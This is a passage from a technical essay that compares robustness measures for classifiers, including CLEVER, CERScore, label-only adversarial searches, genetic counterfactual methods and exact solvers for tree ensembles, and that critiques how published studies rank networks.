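*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many random guesses an evaluator would need. For an even chance of finding an up-or-down direction on a CIFAR-10 image whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1, the evaluator would have to try about 15 trillion directions, if the formula's unspecified constant is 1. This is a cautious upper limit. A normal approximation suggests that about 46 million would be enough, which is still far too many. RayS avoids most of this work by reversing whole blocks of pixels at once, which it can do because neighbouring pixels often need to move in the same direction.

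Recent work mainly tries to reduce the number of queries. ADBA compares two directions at a time instead of measuring the distance along each one. Liu and colleagues use the image's frequency content to choose a better starting direction without queries, and preserve its patterns during the search. Their method outperformed earlier label-only searches on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially when few queries were available.

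Other methods use gradients from a substitute model that the evaluator can inspect. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) takes this approach, and its tests include a Transformer. According to Liu and colleagues, such methods become much less effective when the substitute has a different architecture from the target. An auditor who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore can't rely on them to reduce the number of queries.

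Benchmarks now commonly report distances at several query budgets. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) gives median ℓ2 distances for up to 20,000 queries on four architectures. It also counts how many searches reduce their starting distance by half or three-quarters. This count depends on the starting image, since halving a large distance can still leave the counterfactual far from the original image.

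### The quality of genetic search

CERTIFAI's genetic search also needs only labels, but it doesn't use them to estimate a direction. On an MNIST digit it could take up to 30 million predictions, 1,500 times HopSkipJump's largest budget in the table. The two methods measured distance differently, so their results don't show which found closer counterfactuals.

*GeCo* (2021), which introduced a later genetic search for tabular data, compares that search directly with CERTIFAI. CERTIFAI's code was not public, so *GeCo* used its own version. The results of this version depended heavily on the initial population of counterfactuals, and GeCo found closer counterfactuals much faster. However, this version drew its initial population from a dataset, which sometimes contained no counterfactual that met the constraints. The original algorithm generates random inputs, so some of the weakness may come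 from the new version.

GeCo starts from the original input and changes only a few features at first. It keeps candidates that don't change the decision, which CERTIFAI removes, but ranks them below all valid counterfactuals and uses the model's probability to estimate how close each one is to a different decision. This makes better use of the population, but it requires probabilities, so GeCo can't replace CERTIFAI when the model returns only labels.

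Later genetic methods pursue several aims at once. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, describe a method from 2020 called MOC, which considers four:

- whether the decision changes
- distance from the original input
- the number of changed features
- distance from the nearest training example

MOC returns a set of solutions, none of which is better than another on every aim. A candidate that fails to change the decision can therefore stay in the set because it does well on the other three aims. Doyle-Finch and Freitas instead rank the aims, with changing the decision always first. In 15 combinations of model and dataset, their method did clearly better than MOC at changing the decision and about equally well on the other aims.

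These improvements matter more for explanations than for robustness scores, because an evaluator measuring robustness would look only for the closest input that changes the classifier's decision.

### Decision trees

The two approaches can behave very differently on a tree with a single threshold. Suppose the tree approves inputs of 0.3 or more and denies the rest, and the original input is 0.5, so the minimum distance is 0.2. The output is constant on either side of the threshold, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER returns its cap, however large that is. Bisection between 0.5 and the denied input 0 tests 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125 and so on. After seven queries, it has found a counterfactual at 0.297, a distance of 0.203, and the boundary is at most 0.004 closer to the original input.

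Estimating slopes from pairs of points doesn't solve CLEVER's problem here. If the margin jumps from 1 to −1 at the threshold, the slope between 0.301 and 0.299 is 1,000, and dividing the margin of 1 by that slope gives a distance of 0.001. A closer pair across the threshold would give an even smaller distance, because a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The exact minimum distance is easy to calculate with access to the tree, even if the tree is large. Each leaf, the end point of a series of tests, covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so the minimum is the smallest distance from the original input to any box with a different decision. But practical systems often use ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees. The decision depends on the combination of leaves the input reaches, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with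 the number of trees.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the exact minimum distance for ensembles by mixed-integer programming. Their program has a 0-or-1 variable for each threshold test. Suppose the ensemble tests whether a feature is below 0.3 and whether it is below 0.6, and call the variables p₁ and p₂. Any number below 0.3 is also below 0.6, so the program requires p₁ ≤ p₂. If the original value is 0.5, the distance the feature must move is

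0.2 p₁ + 0.1 (1 − p₂)

This gives 0.2 for a value below 0.3, 0 for a value between the thresholds, and 0.1 for a value above 0.6. Adding these terms over all features gives the ℓ1 distance, and similar formulas give ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Other variables record which leaf is active in each tree, and further constraints make the leaves agree with the tests. A final constraint requires the leaf values to add up to a different decision. The solver then minimizes the distance subject to all these constraints. When it finishes, it has found a counterfactual and proved that no closer one exists, so the upper and lower bounds are equal.

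This can take a long time. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever gives a particular decision is NP-complete. They convert 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an ensemble. Each condition in the problem becomes one tree, which outputs 1 if the input meets the condition and a large negative number if it does not. The trees' total is positive only if the input meets every condition, so finding an input with a positive total solves the problem. In practice, *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) gives a time of up to an hour per input, depending on model size.

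### Label-only search on tree ensembles

The exact distances provide a test of the searches. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) does this for a boosted-tree classifier of MNIST digits with 200 trees per class. The table compares the ℓ∞ distances the searches found with the exact minimum.

| Method | Access | Distance relative to the minimum | Seconds per image |
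|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Trees | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf-tuple search | Trees | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | Queries | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | Labels | 13.93 | 3.7 |

The leaf-tuple search is their own method. It records which leaf the input reaches in each tree, changes one tree's leaf at a time, and moves to the nearest input that reaches the new combination of leaves. This lets it cross a whole region in one step.

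Label-only searches move in small steps and easily get stuck. Suppose the original input is (0, 0), and a tree gives a different decision in two overlapping regions, one where x₁ ≥ 3 and x₂ ≥ 2, and the other where x₂ ≥ 3. A search that reaches the corner (3, 2) is at an ℓ2 distance of 3.61, and every small step from there either restores the original decision or increases the distance. The nearest counterfactual is (0, 3), at distance 3, but to reach it along the boundary the search would first have to pass through (3, 3), at distance 4.24. An ensemble's boundary can have many such corners. HopSkipJump's estimate of direction also assumes a fairly smooth boundary, which trees do not have.

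These errors matter when comparing different kinds of model. On a handwritten-digit task, Kantchelian and colleagues found tree ensembles more fragile than all the other models they tested, including a neural network and a support vector machine, despite competitive accuracy. A label-only search that stops at eight times the minimum distance on trees but much closer to the minimum on networks could hide or reverse this difference.

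The decision tree already had the lowest scores in CERTIFAI's comparison, and an error of this kind would mean that it was even less robust than it looked. But the ensemble results may not carry over to a single tree or to a genetic search.

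## Whether the two scores rank classifiers alike

A score that gets distances wrong is still useful if it ranks classifiers correctly. In experiments by Weng and colleagues that measured CLEVER and counterfactual distances on the same images and in the same norm, the two often ranked networks differently. Sharma and colleagues found that CERScore and CLEVER rank three ImageNet networks identically, and conclude that a score based only on predictions can measure robustness, but three networks are too few to show this.

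### The ImageNet comparison

Sharma and colleagues scored three networks from the original CLEVER paper on 5,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each of 100 randomly chosen classes. For each image, they used the genetic search to find a counterfactual in the network's second most likely class, and measured distance as 1/SSIM. They also calculated CLEVER scores for the same images against the second most likely class.

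| Network | CERScore | 95% interval | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.17 | 1.09–1.25 | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 | 1.06–1.09 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 | 1.05–1.08 | 0.137 |

The classifiers are in the same order in both columns. According to the abstract of the 2019 version, CERScore "performs comparably" to methods with access to model internals. The main text makes the more cautious claim that the two rankings are "similar".

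The CLEVER averages look reproducible. On a different set of 100 images, Weng and colleagues got 0.234, 0.144 and 0.134 for the same three networks, all within 5 percent of these averages.

The CERScores are harder to assess because the paper does not report how many generations the search ran on ImageNet. With the MNIST settings, the search would need up to 150 billion predictions per network, so it was probably much shorter on ImageNet. Counterfactual distances depend heavily on how long the search runs, and a longer one might have changed the order of the networks.

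### How much the agreement proves

Three networks can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated scores would give the same ranking one time in six. With four networks, this would happen one time in 24.

The confidence intervals also leave the CERScore order uncertain. The intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap between 1.06 and 1.08, and the interval for Inception-v3 begins at 1.09, where MobileNet's ends. Two networks can still differ when their intervals overlap. If all three networks were evaluated on the same images, a better test would calculate the difference between two networks on each image and give an interval for the average difference.

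Sharma and colleagues assumed that the distances follow a normal distribution, which cannot be right for Inception-v3. If they calculated the interval from 5,000 distances in the usual way, its width implies a standard deviation of about 2.9. With a mean of 1.17, a normal distribution that wide would put nearly half the distances below 1, but 1/SSIM is never less than 1 on their scale.

The distances must therefore be very uneven. For example, 4,983 images at a distance of 1 and 17 at a distance of 50 would produce almost exactly the reported average and interval. In that case, Inception-v3 would rank first only because of 17 images. Their counterfactuals would have an SSIM of 0.02 and look almost nothing like the originals, most likely because the search had failed. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but a small share of the images must have a large effect on the average.

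### Two different distances

CLEVER estimates a lower bound on an ℓ2 distance, whereas CERScore averages upper bounds on a 1/SSIM distance. Because these are different distances, we can't conclude that the minimum distance for Inception-v3 lies between 0.229 and 1.17.

The two measures can also disagree about which of two changes is larger. Suppose a patch of an image has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Making every pixel brighter by 0.1 preserves the pattern, and the standard formula gives an SSIM of 0.98, or a distance (1/SSIM) of 1.02. Adding noise that makes a random half of the pixels brighter by 0.08 and the other half darker by 0.08 disrupts the pattern, so the SSIM is only 0.77 and the distance is 1.31. The brightness shift is the larger change in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but the noise is the larger change in 1/SSIM. If the shift changes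 one classifier's prediction and the noise changes another's, the choice of measure determines which classifier looks more robust.

The choice between standard norms can also change the ranking. By the CW attack distances that Weng and colleagues report for the least likely class, MobileNet is the most robust of the three networks in ℓ2 (0.837, against 0.767 for ResNet-50), but ResNet-50 is the most robust in ℓ∞ (0.031, against 0.025 for MobileNet).

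A fair comparison could use ℓ2 for both scores. The genetic search works with any measure of distance, but CLEVER's bound requires a norm, and 1/SSIM is not one.

### The same images and the same norm

The experiments by Weng and colleagues come closer to a fair test. The average distance that the CW attack finds plays the same role as a CERScore. The table compares this distance with CLEVER in ℓ2, using the same 100 ImageNet images and rival classes.

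| Network | Runner-up, CLEVER | Runner-up, CW | Random, CLEVER | Random, CW | Least likely, CLEVER | Least likely, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 0.524 | 0.628 |
| MobileNet | 0.144 | 0.190 | 0.439 | 0.603 | 0.617 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 0.357 | 0.767 |

For runner-up classes, ResNet-50 ranks ahead of MobileNet by CW distance but behind it by both CLEVER and CERScore. For random classes, CLEVER and CW rank the classifiers in exactly opposite orders. For the least likely class, MobileNet ranks first by both measures, but Inception-v3 ranks second by CLEVER and last by CW. Some of the gaps are small, such as 0.595 against 0.603, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so part of the disagreement may be due to chance.

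The two scores can rank the classifiers in opposite orders without either set of numbers being wrong. If the CLEVER averages were true lower bounds, the average minimum distance for random classes would lie between 0.466 and 0.595 for Inception-v3, between 0.439 and 0.603 for MobileNet, and between 0.299 and 0.647 for ResNet-50. Each range contains the one before it, so the true distances could come in any order. For runner-up classes, the range for Inception-v3 lies entirely above the other two, so Inception-v3 would be the most robust. But, as noted earlier, some of its CLEVER scores exceed the CW distances, so they are not reliable lower bounds.

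CLEVER would rank networks perfectly if it were always the same fraction of the true distance. When the target is the runner-up class, however, CLEVER is 82 percent of the CW distance on Inception-v3, 76 percent on MobileNet and 63 percent on ResNet-50. The CW distances for MobileNet and ResNet-50 differ by only 12 percent, so this variation is enough to reverse their order.

A similar check is possible with the same paper's results for eight small networks, four trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10, with 500 test images for each dataset. The next table gives the rank correlation between CLEVER scores and CW distances, calculated from the reported ℓ2 averages. A value of 1 means both rank the networks in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

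| Networks | Runner-up | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (4) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (4) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet (3) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The two scores rank the CIFAR-10 networks in nearly the same order, probably because those networks differ more than the MNIST ones. For runner-up classes, the largest CW distance is almost twice the smallest on CIFAR-10 and about 1.4 times the smallest on MNIST. The MNIST results also include the network with bounded ReLU, whose average CLEVER scores exceeded its attack distances. It ranks first by CLEVER for all three rival classes, but third or last by CW.

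Agreement also depends on the quality of the search. With the runner-up class as the target on ImageNet, I-FGSM, an attack better suited to ℓ∞, found average ℓ2 distances of 2.073 for Inception-v3, 1.771 for MobileNet and 1.682 for ResNet-50. These distances rank the networks in the same order as CLEVER and CERScore, but they are seven to nine times as large as those found by CW. Since CW is the stronger search and its ranking differs from CLEVER's, agreement with CLEVER is not good evidence that a search has found the nearest counterfactuals.

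### Image size and pixel scale

Differences in input format can change the ranking even if the networks are equally sensitive to visible changes. Weng and colleagues give only one input dimension for ImageNet, 150,528, which corresponds to 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. Inception-v3 normally takes 299 by 299 pixels, but they do not state what size each network received.

If Inception-v3 did receive larger images, its ℓ2 distances are not directly comparable with the others. The ℓ2 size of the same visible change grows in proportion to image width, here by a factor of 299/224, or 1.33. Correcting for this would reduce Inception-v3's runner-up CW distance from 0.287 to 0.215, almost the same as ResNet-50's 0.212. Its CLEVER score would fall from 0.234 to 0.175, still the highest of the three. For random classes, its CLEVER score would fall from 0.466 to 0.349, and MobileNet's would be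 the highest.

Pixel scale also matters, because the same change to an image is twice as large for a network that takes pixel values from −1 to 1 as for one that takes values from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't state each network's scale, so we can't rule out this problem either.

SSIM does not grow with the number of pixels in this way, but a larger image gives the genetic search more features to adjust. If this made the search stop further from the boundary on Inception-v3, the network's CERScore would be too high. The larger input could then explain why Inception-v3 ranks first on both scores in the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, even if the network is not more robust.

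### What an average hides

Rankings of classifiers usually compare average scores, which can favour the wrong model. The extreme case is a useless classifier that gives every input the same class. Its CERScore is undefined because it has no counterfactuals, but its margin may be constant, in which case CLEVER returns its cap. A classifier that changes its decision only in one remote region is almost as useless, yet its CERScore is very high.

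An average can also hide fragile inputs. Suppose classifier A has a minimum distance of 1 on 90 images and 0.01 on another 10, while classifier B has a minimum distance of 0.8 on all 100. A has the higher average, 0.90 against 0.80. But an attacker who can change an image by 0.1 can alter A's decision on 10 images and B's on none.

The 1/SSIM distance makes this worse because its minimum is 1, not 0. The most fragile images therefore barely lower the average, while a few very dissimilar counterfactuals can raise it a lot. A median, or the share of images below a chosen distance, would be less sensitive to these outliers.

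Zhang and colleagues measure robustness with the Fisher information matrix. They average the images' sensitivities in two ways, which rank two networks in opposite orders. When they average the sensitivities directly, the Transformer ViT-B-16 looks more robust than ResNet18, with 0.61 against 0.77 (lower is better). When they average the reciprocals, ResNet18 looks more robust, with 124.61 against 77.36 (higher is better). Averaging the reciprocals gives most weight to the least sensitive images. For a third network, VGG16, the average sensitivity is 0.09, whose reciprocal is about 11, but the average reciprocal is 97,686.

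### Accuracy and distance

Evaluators must also decide what to do with images that a network misclassifies. Weng and colleagues skip them, which is reasonable for a single network, since an attacker has no need to change a decision that is already wrong. But skipping them complicates comparisons between networks, because each network would lose a different set of images. Weng and colleagues give MobileNet's accuracy as 70.6 percent, so this rule would remove about three in ten images from a typical sample.

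Leaving misclassified images out of the average can give a less accurate network a higher score. Suppose network A classifies 100 images correctly, with a distance of 1 on 70 easy images and 0.2 on 30 hard ones. Its average is 0.76. Network B has the same distances on the easy images but misclassifies all the hard ones. If the evaluator skips those errors, B's average is 1.00, higher than A's. If the evaluator counts each error as a distance of zero, B's average is 0.70, and A ranks higher, as expected.

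Including errors at their full distance, as CERScore's definition allows, creates a different problem, because a network scores higher when its misclassified images are far from any boundary and therefore hard to correct. Sharma and colleagues group the ImageNet images by predicted class and do not mention removing errors. Reporting accuracy separately, and comparing distances only on images that every network classifies correctly, would avoid both problems.

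High accuracy does not imply large distances. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) compared models with nearly the same accuracy. Each model consisted of a pretrained encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. For each input, they ran a gradient-based search that moved the embedding, within a fixed distance and number of steps, to change the model's decision. On MNIST, a ResNet-50 model and a Transformer model differed by 0.01 in accuracy but by 0.65 in the share of inputs on which the search succeeded. For two language models that classify film reviews, the difference in accuracy rounded to zero, and the difference in that share was 0.19.

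The scale of the embeddings may explain part of these gaps. If we double every number in an embedding and halve the classifier's weights, all decisions stay the same but the distance to the boundary doubles. A search with a fixed limit would then succeed less often.

A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier. Success rates still varied substantially between random starting points, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Gemou and colleagues also varied how strongly training penalised large weights. Classifiers with a greater average distance to the boundary had lower success rates, and accuracy again changed little.

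They estimate this distance by dividing the margin over the runner-up class by the norm of its gradient. For a linear classifier, CLEVER would give the same result, apart from its cap, because the gradient is the same everywhere. The experiment therefore supports a link between a CLEVER-like score and the success of counterfactual search, but only in a setting where the two should agree anyway. It doesn't test whether the two agree on a full network's curved boundaries in image space.

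The reported average distance is not a CERScore, because it includes failed searches, which stop inside the fixed limit. If the limit is 1 and the minimum distances for two inputs are 0.5 and 3, the second search contributes at most 1 instead of 3. A robust model's reported average can therefore be much lower than its true average minimum distance.

### Scores that are not CLEVER

The study by Zhang and colleagues also seems to offer a newer comparison of CLEVER with the CW attack. It covers four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. In both columns, lower numbers are supposed to mean greater robustness.

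| Network | Value labelled CLEVER | CW attack success |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 1.11 | 14.29% |
| ViT-B-16 | 1.35 | 39.39% |
| ResNet18 | 1.99 | 22.97% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.93 | 54.55% |

The two columns agree on the first and last networks but disagree on the middle two. However, neither column contains the quantity its name suggests. A CLEVER score is a distance, so higher should be better. Zhang and colleagues use the name for the sampled gradient norm, without dividing the margin by it. Multiplying all of the network's raw outputs by ten makes this norm ten times as large but leaves a real CLEVER score unchanged.

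Another problem with the derivation is that it defines the margin as the output for the predicted class minus the output for the true class. For a correctly classified image, the two classes are the same, so the margin is zero everywhere.

The CW column gives the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeded. It doesn't measure how far away the counterfactuals were. The attack ran for only 20 steps, whereas Weng and colleagues ran it for 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and reported success on every image. A success rate of 14 percent therefore probably reflects the attack's settings as well as the network.

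On CIFAR-100, the order again depends on the measure. ViT-B-16 has a lower gradient norm than ResNet18 (1.21 against 1.81) but a higher attack success rate (65.22 percent against 62.07 percent). A gap of 3 percentage points could easily be chance, even with the 500 images the study describes. The percentages match 30 successes out of 46 images and 36 out of 58, which suggests that the attack tests used far fewer than 500 images.

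Another table in the study shows that rankings can change with the dataset. Before adversarial training, VGG16 had the lowest gradient norm of the four networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but the highest on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* mislabels CLEVER more seriously, listing it among its "certified robustness metrics". Its "CLEVER" is the average ℓ2 distance between 100 samples of one traffic class. The formula doesn't include the classifier, so a neural network and a random forest must get the same score on the same samples, and the score cannot rank them. It also certifies nothing. A class whose samples lie 0.1 apart would score 0.1 even if the nearest decision boundary were 5 away.

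This value is closer to part of CERTIFAI's method than to CLEVER, because NCERScore's denominator averages the same quantity over all classes. The study's separate "perturbability" score uses almost the same formula but divides by N² instead of N(N − 1). On the same 100 samples, the two scores would differ by exactly 1 percent, so they are not independent evidence.

The study's attack results do not depend on this score. The random forest had the highest accuracy on ordinary traffic, 99.98 percent. Its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points on inputs that the researchers had altered to fool the neural network, changing each standardised feature by at most 0.01. The neural network itself kept 95.5 percent accuracy under the same attack. This is further evidence that accuracy on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to robustness.

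### A comparison that could settle the question

Only a comparison with known minimum distances can show which score ranks classifiers correctly, and such evidence is scarce. The experiment with exact ℓ∞ distances described earlier covers just two small MNIST networks. For random and least likely rival classes, the two-layer network is more robust than the three-layer one by exact distance, and CLEVER gives the same order. For runner-up classes, CLEVER reverses the order, but the exact distances are almost equal, at 0.041 and 0.042. The CW attack ranks the networks correctly for runner-up and least likely classes and gives a tie for random ones. These results are encouraging for both scores, but with two networks, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

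A better test would use perhaps 20 networks with different architectures and training methods, all small enough for an exact solver. When two rankings of n models are unrelated, their rank correlation has a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1)

If the two scores were unrelated, their Spearman rank correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.71 with three models and 0.23 with 20, so with 20 models a correlation of 0.7 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. At the solver's speed on the three-layer MNIST network, running 100 images on each of 20 networks would take between 9,400 and 25,200 hours for one rival class, which is feasible if many machines share the work.

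All the networks should be tested on the same images, at the same size and pixel scale, and only on images they all classify correctly. The rival class must also be the same. The evaluator could fix a rival for each image or allow any change of decision. Using each network's second most likely class does not ensure a shared rival, because for a photograph of a cat it might be "dog" for one network and "fox" for another. CLEVER and the counterfactual search should use the same norm. The evaluator should also try several radii for CLEVER and several query budgets for the search, since either setting could change the ranking.

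The results should include the rank correlation of each score with the exact distances, with an interval from resampling the images. Medians and the lowest tenth of the distances would show whether a ranking holds for fragile inputs as well as on average. Some of the networks should mask their gradients, because CLEVER is most likely to fail on those. The test should also include tree ensembles, whose exact distances a solver can find. CLEVER cannot score them meaningfully, but they would show whether the counterfactual search overestimates distances by a similar factor on trees and networks. It needs to do so for its scores to rank the two kinds of model correctly.
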